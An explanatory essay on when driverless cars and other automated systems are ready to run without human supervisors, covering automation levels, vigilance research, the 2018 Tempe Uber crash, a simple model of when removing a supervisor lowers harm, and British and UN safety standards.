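# When an automated system is ready to run without human supervision, and what it costs to remove the human too early

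## What does it mean to remove the human supervisor?

Many automated systems start out with a human supervisor, who watches the system and intervenes when it errs. Pilots supervise autopilots, doctors supervise software that reads scans, and safety drivers supervise self-driving test cars. A system that needs full-time supervision saves little labour, so its developer eventually wants to remove the supervisor, and someone has to judge whether the system is ready. The readiness threshold is the level of demonstrated performance at which the supervisor may be removed. Driverless cars are the best place to study this threshold, because companies have removed the driver at scale and the results are on record.

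A robotaxi is a taxi driven by an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task within stated conditions. At first, a safety driver sits behind the wheel with the same pedals and view of the road as any motorist, and can override the system in about the time it takes to move a foot. California requires this stage. A manufacturer must test with a driver on board, and then without one, before it may deploy driverless cars commercially, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

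Later the company moves the person to the passenger seat. From there the person can still see the road but can't steer, and can use only whatever stop control is within reach. Next the person follows in a second car, with a worse view and no physical access to the first car's controls. After that, the person may watch camera feeds over a data link from an office. In the last stage nobody watches the car, and office staff respond only when it sends them a request.

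Tesla's service in Austin, Texas, went through most of this in little over a year. According to Geo News' *Elon Musk's Tesla robotaxi expanded to Austin without human safety drivers*, the company began in June 2025 with a monitor in the passenger seat and tested without one that December. When it then opened rides without a monitor to the public, observers saw a chase car following the taxis. Electrek's *Tesla didn't remove the Robotaxi safety monitor* (2026) objected that the monitor had just moved to another car, though Electrek was inferring that the people in that car could intervene. By August 2026, a crowdsourced project had logged 170 rides over two weeks with no monitor on board, but The Next Web's *Tesla's Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* noted that an empty seat did not show what remote staff were doing.

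Supervision usually moves or decreases before it ends, but the usual terms don't show this. The ISO/SAE standard *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) defines operation as driverless when the car is empty or when nobody on board is driving or ready to take over. Companies also call this rider-only operation. The definition depends only on who is in the car, so it covers a robotaxi closely followed by a chase car as well as one that nobody anywhere is watching.

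### Who watches, and who is the fallback

The same standard sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Levels 2, 3 and 4, the only ones that matter here, differ in who watches the road and who serves as the fallback, meaning the person or system that brings the car to a safe state when the automation fails or reaches its limits. Tellis's presentation of work by six carmakers, *Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables*, uses the example of a traffic-jam feature that meets something outside its limits, such as debris that has fallen from a truck.

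| Level | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback | Debris falls from a truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (partial) | The driver | The driver | The driver has to notice it and act, perhaps with no warning |
| 3 (conditional) | The system | The driver, on request | The system detects its limit and calls the driver back in time |
| 4 (high) | The system | The system | The system finds a safe place and stops there |

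A Level 2 system may miss things, provided it behaves predictably, because a person is supervising it. A Level 4 system must detect and respond to everything relevant within its operating limits, check continuously that it is still within them, and come to a stop in a safe place before it leaves them. Engineers call this safe stop the minimal risk condition. According to Tellis, the system must also detect when handing control to a person would be dangerous, and keep control in those cases.

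This is why the step from Level 2 to Level 4 is a change of task as well as a gain in reliability. A supervised car can build up a superb record without ever doing some of these things, because the person in the seat does them. That record shows that the car and the person together drive well, but not whether the car can recognise that it is in trouble and get itself off the road.

These limits are the car's operating conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain. They include the places, roads, speeds, weather and hours for which its makers designed it and regulators approved it. A taxi may qualify as Level 4 only in one city and only when it isn't snowing. The boundary is sharp on paper but often unclear on the road. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman points out that it's hard to say how worn a lane marking can get before a camera loses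 it, or how dense haze must be to count as fog. An automated system without a supervisor has to enforce its own limits. Koopman wants it to do so even at Level 2, because he thinks human supervisors are bad at making these judgments.

The levels describe the role that a design assigns to the human, not what the human actually does. A driver who has stopped looking at the road still counts as the driver. Because the manufacturer declares the role, a Level 2 car with an attentive owner and a Level 4 test car with a safety driver can look the same to a bystander. This creates what Koopman calls the "Level 2 Loophole", in which a company that keeps someone nominally in charge can escape the state laws that apply only from Level 3 upwards and can blame that person for a crash.

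### Help from a distance

Almost every driverless fleet keeps people in an office, and whether they count as supervisors depends on what they do. In remote assistance, a person gives the vehicle advice or permission while the vehicle keeps control. AVSC (2023), a consortium of carmakers and developers, describes this as guidance without direct control. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes. According to an SAE interview in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), this difference can determine a vehicle's level of automation. If an empty car needs a remote person to drive it past an obstacle, it is Level 3, because a human is still its fallback. If it needs only instructions and carries out the manoeuvre itself, it is Level 4.

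Supervision arguably depends more on who has to notice the problem. A supervisor watches and decides when to step in. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, says its staff do not watch cars to spot trouble, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. This is easy to believe, because only about 70 people are on duty for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). If so, a car that makes a mistake without detecting it gets no help.

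The boundary between helping and driving is also less clear than the definitions suggest. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven companies for *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) and learned that Tesla's remote staff may drive its cars at up to 10 miles per hour. All seven companies said their systems would disregard dangerous advice. Yet federal investigators found that a Waymo car had relied on wrong information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus with its stop sign out. None of the seven would disclose how often their cars get help, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the supervisor's work has ended and how much has moved to remote staff.

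Regulators have not settled the terminology either. GlobalAutoRegs lists a proposal for the second version of the United Nations rules on automated driving, titled *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The proposal notes that the existing text mentions remote functions 19 times but defines only one of them, remote termination.

### The risk that remains

Some risk remains after every safety measure has been applied. Vehicle standards usually require this residual risk to be low enough for society to accept, a test called the absence of unreasonable risk. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo applies the test to each new release, using twelve criteria that range from cybersecurity to predicted collisions. The paper gives no numerical targets, explaining that industry and regulators still have to agree on them.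 California's new rules let the state revoke a permit over an "unreasonable risk" but, as Covington observes, do not define the phrase.

Because no single number can show that a system is safe enough for a stated use, developers make a safety case, which is a structured argument for that claim, backed by evidence. A safety case for dry streets in Phoenix doesn't show that the system is safe in Boston in January. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN rules of June 2026 are based on this approach. The rules also require systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). British law has a similar benchmark, the careful and competent driver, and both standards are higher than the average motorist's performance.

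### Three rates of harm

Whether to remove the supervisor depends on three quantities, each an amount of harm per unit of work, such as a mile, a flight or a scan. For cars, a common measure is serious-injury crashes per million miles, meaning crashes in which police record someone as killed or incapacitated.

The human rate is the rate of harm people cause when they do the task alone. The human benchmark is an estimate of that rate for comparable roads and conditions. The machine rate is the rate of harm when the machine works without a supervisor, and the supervised rate is the rate when a person watches it.

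Companies that call a car "safer than a human driver" are comparing the machine's rate of harm with the human driver's. That comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that the supervisor is useless. People and machines tend to fail in different ways. People drive drunk or look at their phones, while a machine may misread a temporary barrier that any sober adult would understand at a glance. Each can prevent some of the other's failures, so the rate with a supervised machine may be lower than with either alone. Suppose the machine alone did half the harm of a human driver, and a supervisor prevented half of that. Removing the supervisor would then double the service's harm, even though it would still be twice as safe as ordinary driving.

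The supervisor may not help this much. People can grab the wheel at the wrong moment, and they get worse at watching as the machine gets better. Koopman describes a car that stops correctly at 999 stop signs in a row, and finds it hard to believe that anyone would be ready to brake at the thousandth. When the supervisor stops paying attention, the supervised rate rises towards the machine rate, and the supervisor mostly adds expense.

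As long as the supervisor stays, the road record shows only the collision rate with supervision. The decision to remove the supervisor depends on the rate without supervision, which nobody can observe directly until the supervisor has left, so developers have to estimate it. In one method, described by Favarò and colleagues, Waymo adds the collisions that happened to those that simulation shows would have happened without the supervisor. It then compares this total, which depends heavily on the simulation, with a human benchmark adjusted for the conditions.

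Whether an unsupervised system should be compared with the supervised one or with human drivers depends on what would happen if the supervisor stayed. For a passenger who would otherwise ride in the same taxi with a monitor on board, the comparison is with the supervised rate of harm, and removing the monitor may well make the trip more dangerous. But a company that pays a monitor for every car will probably run fewer cars, and people will drive themselves on many of the trips those cars would have made, at the human rate. Removing the monitor can therefore raise the harm per mile within the fleet but lower the total on the roads, so both sides of the argument about robotaxis can be right about the comparison they make.

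### Too early and too late

A company can remove the supervisor too early, while the machine still makes dangerous errors more often than society would accept and more often than it would with a person on board. Those errors first harm passengers, who at least chose the ride, as well as pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, who didn't. The company suffers later if a regulator suspends its permit or the public stops trusting it, and some of that distrust is likely to extend to more careful competitors.

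A company can also remove the supervisor too late. The visible cost is wages, which the company pays and passes on to its customers. The delay also affects supervisors, who spend their days on a monotonous task that people do poorly and often take the blame when it goes wrong. The greater harm may be to people whom a human driver injures on a trip that a driverless car would have completed safely. When a car with no one in the driver's seat crashes, there is a known victim, a video and an investigation, but no one can tell which ordinary crashes a robotaxi would have prevented.

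Regulators have an incentive to delay, because they can expect a hearing if they approve a system too soon but usually face no criticism if they approve it too late. Companies often have the opposite incentive, because they pay for supervisors every day and pay for a disaster only if one occurs. However, delay leads to more deaths only if the machine's rate of harm really is below the human rate. If it isn't, keeping the supervisor costs money but protects people from harm.

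## How well does a person supervise a machine that rarely fails?

A supervisor prevents harm mainly by catching the machine's errors. Psychologists knew decades before anyone tested a driverless car that people tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

During the Second World War, British radar operators on long watches missed echoes they should have seen. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory and described the results in *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). For two hours, his volunteers watched a pointer move around a dial one step at a time, and they had to respond whenever it jumped two steps. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour, although the jumps were no harder to see. Those jumps still came every few minutes, whereas a safety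 driver in a good test car may wait days for something to go wrong.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, argued that designers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator's job becomes mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. People are bad at watching, as Mackworth found. Taking over requires skill, which operators lose if they rarely run the plant by hand. They then need that skill in an emergency, when the plant is behaving strangely and even a practised operator would struggle. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

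Koopman's example of the thousandth stop sign rests on this argument. He adds that drivers learn from a car's behaviour to stay ready for the situations it handles badly and stop worrying about the ones it handles well. He therefore thinks a car that stops at most red lights is arguably more dangerous than one that stops at none, because drivers of the second car know they always have to brake themselves.

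Making people watch the road helps, but it doesn't ensure that they act when they need to. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues had drivers supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the driver had to act. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers also tried explaining the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers crashed into the object while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it.

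This result matters because the usual remedy for inattention is a camera that follows the driver's eyes. If the driver doesn't respond to the camera's alarm, Koopman wants the car to drive more cautiously and eventually stop somewhere safe. That would probably prevent many crashes that involve phones or sleep, but a camera can't easily detect a driver who is looking in the right direction but trusts the car too much.

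### How long it takes to take over

A safety driver usually has to notice a problem without help. The driver of a Level 3 car may look away, but the car must alert them when they need to take over. *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025) reports that earlier studies suggested about 7 seconds' notice may be enough for a safe takeover, and that the UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires at least 10. Ten seconds is often enough for a driver who was doing something undemanding, but a driver who was absorbed in a difficult task or who looks up into complicated city traffic may need longer. Hua and colleagues found no universally accepted threshold.

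The UN regulation now covers speeds of up to 130 kilometres per hour, at which a car travels about 360 metres in 10 seconds. The system must either recognise a problem from that far away or keep driving safely while the person gets ready to take over. This is feasible when a mapped road ends or the weather changes gradually, but not when something suddenly appears in front of the car. A human can help then only if they are already paying attention.

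Some drivers in the studies that Hua and colleagues reviewed slept, left the driver's seat or drove drunk while the automation was on. Koopman estimates that supervisors whose minds have wandered can take tens of seconds to understand the situation again, but an uneventful drive can turn fatal in a few seconds.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes on an established test route. It approached the crash site at 45 miles per hour on a dry, lit road, with one operator in the driver's seat.

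| Seconds before impact | The automated driving system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 5.6 to 1.2 | Reclassifies her, including as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and fails to predict her path | Is looking down |
| 1.2 | Determines that a collision is imminent, but its design rules out emergency braking | Is looking down |
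| About 1 | Still does not brake hard | Looks up at the road |
| 0.02 | Hits the woman at 39 miles per hour an instant later | Begins to steer |

The operator was streaming a television show. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least make the impact less severe. An alarm would have been a poor substitute for attention, because even if the car had sounded one the moment it detected the woman, the operator would have had 5.6 seconds to take over, less than the 7 that takeover studies suggest are needed.

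The machine's errors came from its engineers' decisions. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the investigators' finding that the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. Uber had also ruled out emergency braking when braking could soften a crash but not prevent it, and relied on the operator instead. While its own system was driving, Uber switched off the Volvo's factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. The operator was therefore the last protection against an error the designers could have expected.

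The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks and supervising its operators badly, and for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. The investigators also criticised Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and listed the woman's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, while impaired by drugs, as a contributing factor.

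Less than five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019), while its competitor Cruise kept two. A new tablet interface had made monitoring simpler, but the NTSB found that losing the second operator still gave the remaining one more to do and removed a safeguard. A second operator might well have noticed that the first was watching television. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, monitored operators' attention in real time and left Volvo's safety systems available. It also told investigators that its new software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

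The crash shows that a machine's failure rate depends partly on what its designers leave to the supervisor. If engineers turn off emergency braking because a person is there to brake, they can't remove that person and assume the rest of the car is ready. We can't infer from one crash how often safety drivers miss hazards, and this driver was watching television, which presumably few of them do at work.

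### When removal lowers harm

A machine can improve while the combination of machine and supervisor gets worse. Suppose a company tests two versions of its car, and every failure the supervisor misses causes a crash.

| Invented figures | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between failures | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Share of failures the supervisor catches | 99.9% | 90% |
| Miles between crashes with the supervisor | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
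| Miles between crashes without the supervisor | 1,000 | 50,000 |

In a million miles, version A of a car fails 1,000 times, and its alert supervisor misses one failure. Version B fails only 20 times, but its bored supervisor misses two. Version B is fifty times more reliable, yet under supervision it crashes twice as often. To match version A, version B's supervisor would have to catch 95% of the failures.

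Version B would crash 20 times per million miles on its own, but it crashes only twice with the bored supervisor. Removing the supervisor would therefore make crashes ten times as frequent. The company might wrongly conclude from the crash record alone that the supervisor has become useless.

Supervisors can also cause crashes by intervening when they shouldn't. Let *f* be the rate at which the machine fails, *c* the share of those failures that the supervisor catches, and *e* the rate of crashes that the supervisor adds. With the supervisor on board, the crash rate is *f*(1 − *c*) + *e*. Without the supervisor it is *f*. Removal lowers harm only when

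*f* < *f*(1 − *c*) + *e*

which simplifies to

*fc* < *e*.

Removing the supervisor makes the car safer only if the supervisor causes more crashes than they prevent. Shladover and Bishop took a similar position in *Road Transport Automation as a Public–Private Enterprise*, a white paper for a 2015 symposium. Where safety is the main goal, they wanted the driver to stay vigilant until someone could verify that the automation is safer without the driver's involvement than with it.

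For version B, *fc* is 18 crashes per million miles. A trained driver who seldom touches the controls is unlikely to cause that many. But as the machine improves, the supervisor has fewer failures to catch and can still cause crashes. Suppose a supervisor catches half of the failures and causes one crash per 10 million miles. Removing that supervisor would lower the crash rate once the machine failed less than once per 5 million miles.

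The formula counts every crash equally, so if supervisors mostly prevent deaths and mostly cause dented bumpers, *f* and *e* have to measure harm rather than the number of crashes. It also assumes that the machine fails as often after the supervisor leaves as before, which would have been a dangerous assumption about Uber's car in Tempe.

Perversely, a company can also satisfy the rule by supervising badly. If the supervisor is asleep, *c* is zero and removing them makes the system no less safe. The company should then ask whether it could improve its supervision, as Uber did after the crash. Whoever judges readiness should compare the machine alone with the machine under a well-supported supervisor, or at least explain why better supervision isn't practical.

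### Do people make good machines worse?

Figures for *e* in cars are hard to find. Remote staff were driving in some of Tesla's robotaxi crashes, which at least shows that human control can go wrong in this setting. The best evidence that people can make a good system worse comes from research on AI advice.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI alone, and the two together did a task. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone.

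The average includes both gains and losses. The combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 in tasks where people were better than the AI, but adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 in tasks where the AI was better. One plausible explanation is that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging when it is wrong, so they reject too many good answers, as doctors do when they override correct AI advice, and accept too many bad ones.

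These results do not transfer easily to a safety driver. In most of the experiments, people made decisions about separate cases, often seeing the AI's answer and making the final choice each time. A safety driver intervenes rarely and under time pressure, so has fewer chances to spoil a good decision by the machine. The experiments also date from 2020 to 2023, and their results varied widely. They are a good reason to doubt that adding a human always helps, but they don't provide a value of *e* for any car.

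### Supervised cars on the road in 2026

Crashes in supervised testing show which errors supervisors fail to prevent. In May 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation of Avride, which has carried passengers in Dallas through Uber's app since December 2025. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, from a fleet of about 200 cars. Every car had an operator in the driver's seat. Videos show the cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for traffic ahead and hitting stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. The crashes damaged property and allegedly caused one minor injury.

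Only one of the reports mentions a monitor trying to intervene, according to KERA News' *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* (2026). This suggests that most of the monitors either didn't see the crash coming or saw it too late, although a brief report may omit a failed attempt. Some situations may also be very hard to supervise. One Avride car hit the door of a parked truck, and it can be hard to tell whether a car will hit an obstacle or clear it by a few inches. Avride told the news site Statement that other road users caused many of the situations, and KERA News confirms that some crashes involved drivers who turned into Avride's cars.

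These crashes don't show that Avride's monitors are useless, because when a monitor brakes in time, there is no crash to report. Without monitors, the cars might have crashed more than 16 times. But without the number of successful interventions, we can't tell whether the 16 crashes were most of the cars' dangerous errors or a tiny fraction of them.

Supervisors can also get hurt. In August 2026 the news site TechCrunch reported on injury records that Waymo's driving contractor and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had filed with the federal workplace safety agency. The records cover at least 24 injuries to test drivers in 2024 and 2025, including sprains and whiplash, according to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *谷歌亚马逊自动驾驶翻车！安全员变身试验品* (2026), attributes 16 to Waymo's contractor and up to eight to Zoox, and says sudden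 braking and swerving caused them, not collisions. One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after unexplained braking, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*.

The injuries became more common as the companies drove more test miles, according to Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers*, so the rise doesn't show that the cars got worse. The records are also incomplete because the agency requires companies to report only some injuries, as Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* explains. Zoox drivers told TechCrunch that in July 2026 their cars were still braking too hard when the system wrongly detected an obstacle.

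A supervisor can do little about this kind of error, because the car has braked before anyone can react. Koopman regards such sudden misbehaviour as a design defect and thinks nobody should blame the supervisor for it. The same jolt would injure nobody inside an empty test car, so a full account of the harm supervision adds should include injuries to supervisors. Sudden braking would still endanger other road users if the supervisors were removed. In 2024 NHTSA investigated Zoox after two of its cars braked suddenly and motorcyclists ran into them from behind.

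## How safe must the machine be?

Even if a regulator knew exactly how often an unsupervised car would crash, someone would still have to decide what crash rate is acceptable. Most proposed standards compare the car with human drivers, but they differ on which drivers.

The loosest common standard is that the car must be safer than the average driver. That average includes people who drive drunk, half asleep or while reading their phones. Careful, competent drivers crash less often. Suppose drivers in a city cover a billion miles a year and have 100 serious-injury crashes, and that impaired and distracted drivers account for a tenth of the miles but 40 of the crashes. Everyone else has 60 crashes in 900 million miles, or about 67 per billion miles.

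| Standard | Serious-injury crashes allowed per billion miles (invented baseline) |
|---|---|
| Safer than the average driver | Just under 100 |
| 10% safer than the average driver | 90 |
| As safe as sober, attentive drivers | 67 |
| Four to five times as safe as the average driver | 20 to 25 |
| Ten times as safe | 10 |
| A hundred times as safe | 1 |

In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), Koopman and the law professor William Widen trace the 10% margin to a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves, who essentially argued that any measurable fall in deaths is a reason to deploy sooner. The newsletter Changing Lanes, in *Ten Times Safer*, calls for a tenfold improvement. The margins of four to five times and a hundred times come from research on what the public would accept.

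Other standards don't fit on this scale. One is that the car should never be at fault in a crash. This would permit any number of crashes for which someone else is legally to blame. A car that often brakes for imaginary obstacles might pass, because the law usually blames the driver who hits it from behind.

A regulator could also set a fixed limit, such as a maximum number of deaths per billion miles, much as aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The limit would stay the same even if human drivers got worse. But it would be lax on some roads and strict on others. In Pennsylvania, according to Koopman and Widen, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest.

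British workplace law instead requires employers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means they must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. A car ten times as safe as a human driver could fail this test if its maker had left out a cheap fix. Regulators usually add an upper limit on the risk they will tolerate, because otherwise a car more dangerous than a human driver could pass if no affordable improvement remained.

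### Safer than what?

The German car industry's guiding standard is a positive risk balance, which means that automated driving should do less harm overall than human driving, or at least no more. A German government ethics commission proposed the idea in 2017. It thought that licensing automated systems was unjustifiable unless they were expected to reduce harm, but that people could accept technically unavoidable risks once a system had reduced harm overall.

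Railway engineers have a similar rule, known by the French abbreviation GAMAB, that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. The two rules can lead to different conclusions about a robotaxi. The driverless car in the earlier example has a positive risk balance because it did half the harm of human drivers. But it did twice the harm of the supervised car, so it fails the railway rule if it is replacing the supervised car. It passes if it is replacing ordinary driving, which is the comparison the company would presumably choose.

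A safety comparison depends on the cars as well as the drivers. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet of automated cars with a death rate 10% below that of human drivers, entirely because the fleet has automatic emergency braking, which many of the older cars that people drive lack. The new cars would be safer still with people driving them. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy, because the braking system makes up for harm that the computer driver adds.

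Goodall (2023) estimated that early adopters of one automation feature crashed 11% more often with it on than off, although they still crashed much less often than the average American vehicle. A government should care where that safety comes from, even if a pedestrian might not, because requiring emergency braking in every car and leaving people to drive could bring a larger benefit.

### The British choice

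Before a vehicle may drive itself on British roads with nobody monitoring it, the Secretary of State for Transport must decide that it can do so safely and legally. A Statement of Safety Principles will guide that decision. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the principles to aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads safer with the vehicles than without them.

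A fleet could pass one of these tests and fail the other. Cars slightly better than the average driver would make the roads safer if they replaced average drivers, but they would fall short of the standard of a careful and competent driver. Cars that met that standard could still make the roads more dangerous if they added traffic by mostly attracting people who used to take the train.

The choice of driver goes back to a review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform. They put forward three options for how safe a vehicle must be: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver.

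Everyone who responded agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the options. In 2022 the commissions therefore recommended that the law should require the Secretary of State to publish a standard. When the government at the time proposed the competent and careful driver as the standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

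The draft principles of June 2026 keep this standard as a minimum. The department argues that nobody has defined a higher standard that a regulator could measure. When it asked people to describe driving better than careful and competent, many listed the same behaviours as before. It also wants to match the UN rules, and expects that extra British requirements would delay authorisations and the safety benefits it hopes for.

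The argument about measurement is weak. The department has no agreed measure of careful and competent driving, so "half as many injuries as careful drivers" would be no vaguer than "as many injuries as careful drivers". The case for matching other countries is stronger, at least if the common standard is good enough.

The department also decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. Companies will have driven too few miles in Britain to show that they meet one. Crash rates vary between types of road, and problems with some police forces' records make local comparisons unreliable. The Secretary of State has to authorise a fleet before it has a crash record.

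The draft sets out ten principles for how the car should behave, including obeying traffic law, keeping control of the vehicle, anticipating hazards, adapting to weather and staying within its operating conditions. Britain's driving-test and vehicle-approval agencies have already adapted the driving examiners' assessment framework for machines. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering something similar for automated lane keeping, using as its reference a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

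The department believes that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, the fleet will be as safe as those drivers. This is questionable even for people. Respondents to the department's earlier call for evidence pointed to research showing that new drivers become significantly safer in the months after they pass a test of their behaviour. A machine may drive impeccably for an examiner and still fail in a situation that the test didn't include, so a test can reveal a bad driver but can't establish that serious crashes are rare.

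Statistics still have a place in the draft. If a company compares its cars with human drivers, those drivers should come from comparable places and be sober, attentive and law-abiding. This prevents the company from making its cars look safer by choosing a weak comparison. The Secretary of State must also report every year on whether the fleet is meeting the Act's two aims.

The department received 80 responses to the call for evidence in 2025, and published a summary, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), alongside the draft. Some respondents thought the careful and competent driver was too low a standard, either because it implied the present number of deaths was acceptable or because machines never get distracted. Others thought it was realistic. A few objected that the phrase has no objective meaning, since case law contains no absolute standard of careless or dangerous driving. Critics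 also disliked the reliance on manufacturers' own safety cases, and thought regulators scrutinised new drugs and learner drivers more independently.

The consultation on the draft itself closed on 9 September 2026. Parliament must approve the principles before they take effect, and the department expects the wider framework to be ready in the second half of 2027.

### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted two sets of rules on automated driving. One is a UN Regulation for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The other is a global technical regulation under a separate agreement, whose members include the United States. Both require the system to be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

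Neither contains a single pass mark. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, contrasts the draft's safety-case approach with a "bright-line performance metric". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the safety case, monitoring after launch, and the manufacturer's safety management system (its procedures for finding and controlling risks). The manufacturer must test on roads, on tracks and in simulation, and show that its simulations are credible.

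This flexibility makes sense because the rules cover everything from motorway driving to complex city streets, and one number would suit few of these uses. But it leaves manufacturers to work out what "competent and careful" means for their vehicle. Guidance that Britain proposed in May 2026 would require them to explain their interpretation, using either a model of a reference driver or a set of behaviours (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). Two companies could meet the same standard by different methods, and outsiders would struggle to tell which car was safer.

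Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that comparing a system with a hypothetical driver is not enough without objective criteria. The objection is especially strong in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA mostly steps in after they are on the road. A European authority can at least question a vague safety case before it approves the car. Consumer Reports therefore wants NHTSA to have safety cases independently assessed if it adopts them.

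The UN Regulation is not yet in force. UN News expected it to take effect in about a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*), but the United Nations (2026) did not formally notify member countries until 30 July 2026, giving them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027.

The forum established the global technical regulation in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026), but this doesn't by itself change any country's law. Each member is expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of the regulation, and can give written notice if it concludes that it can't, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains. China has described a national regulation that adds more detailed provisions to the draft.

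### What an average can hide

Total harm can fall while some people become less safe, and Koopman has argued for years that this is a weakness of any standard based on the total. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars that halve road deaths but harm only children getting on or off school buses. They also quote Goodall's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Pedestrians would face more risk so that other people could travel more safely.

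An average can also hide negligence. In another of their examples, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death happens because an automated car rolled through a stop sign. A motorist who killed someone this way couldn't excuse it by pointing to years of safe driving. It's hard to see why a company should be able to, especially if it could have fixed the fault cheaply.

Past averages may also be a poor guide to future harm, because the cars in a fleet share the same driving software, whereas human drivers rarely all make the same mistake at the same time. Koopman and Widen warn that a bad software update or a large power cut could affect hundreds of cars at once.

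Someone who wants to minimize total deaths can object that rejecting Goodall's vehicle would lead to 900 more. The objection is serious if the only alternative is to go without the vehicle. But the company could often correct the fault, or keep the cars away from places where they perform badly, and save most of the 1,000 occupants without killing the extra pedestrians.

A regulator can require both a good average and acceptable conduct in particular cases. Koopman and Widen regard a positive risk balance as necessary but not sufficient. They would also require companies to limit the transfer of risk to vulnerable people, avoid negligent driving and follow industry safety standards, among other conditions. Changing Lanes combines its tenfold improvement with a rule that the car may not be worse than human drivers in any single set of operating conditions. That rule would identify a car that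 is dangerous in one neighbourhood, but might not identify one that endangers pedestrians to protect passengers on the same streets.

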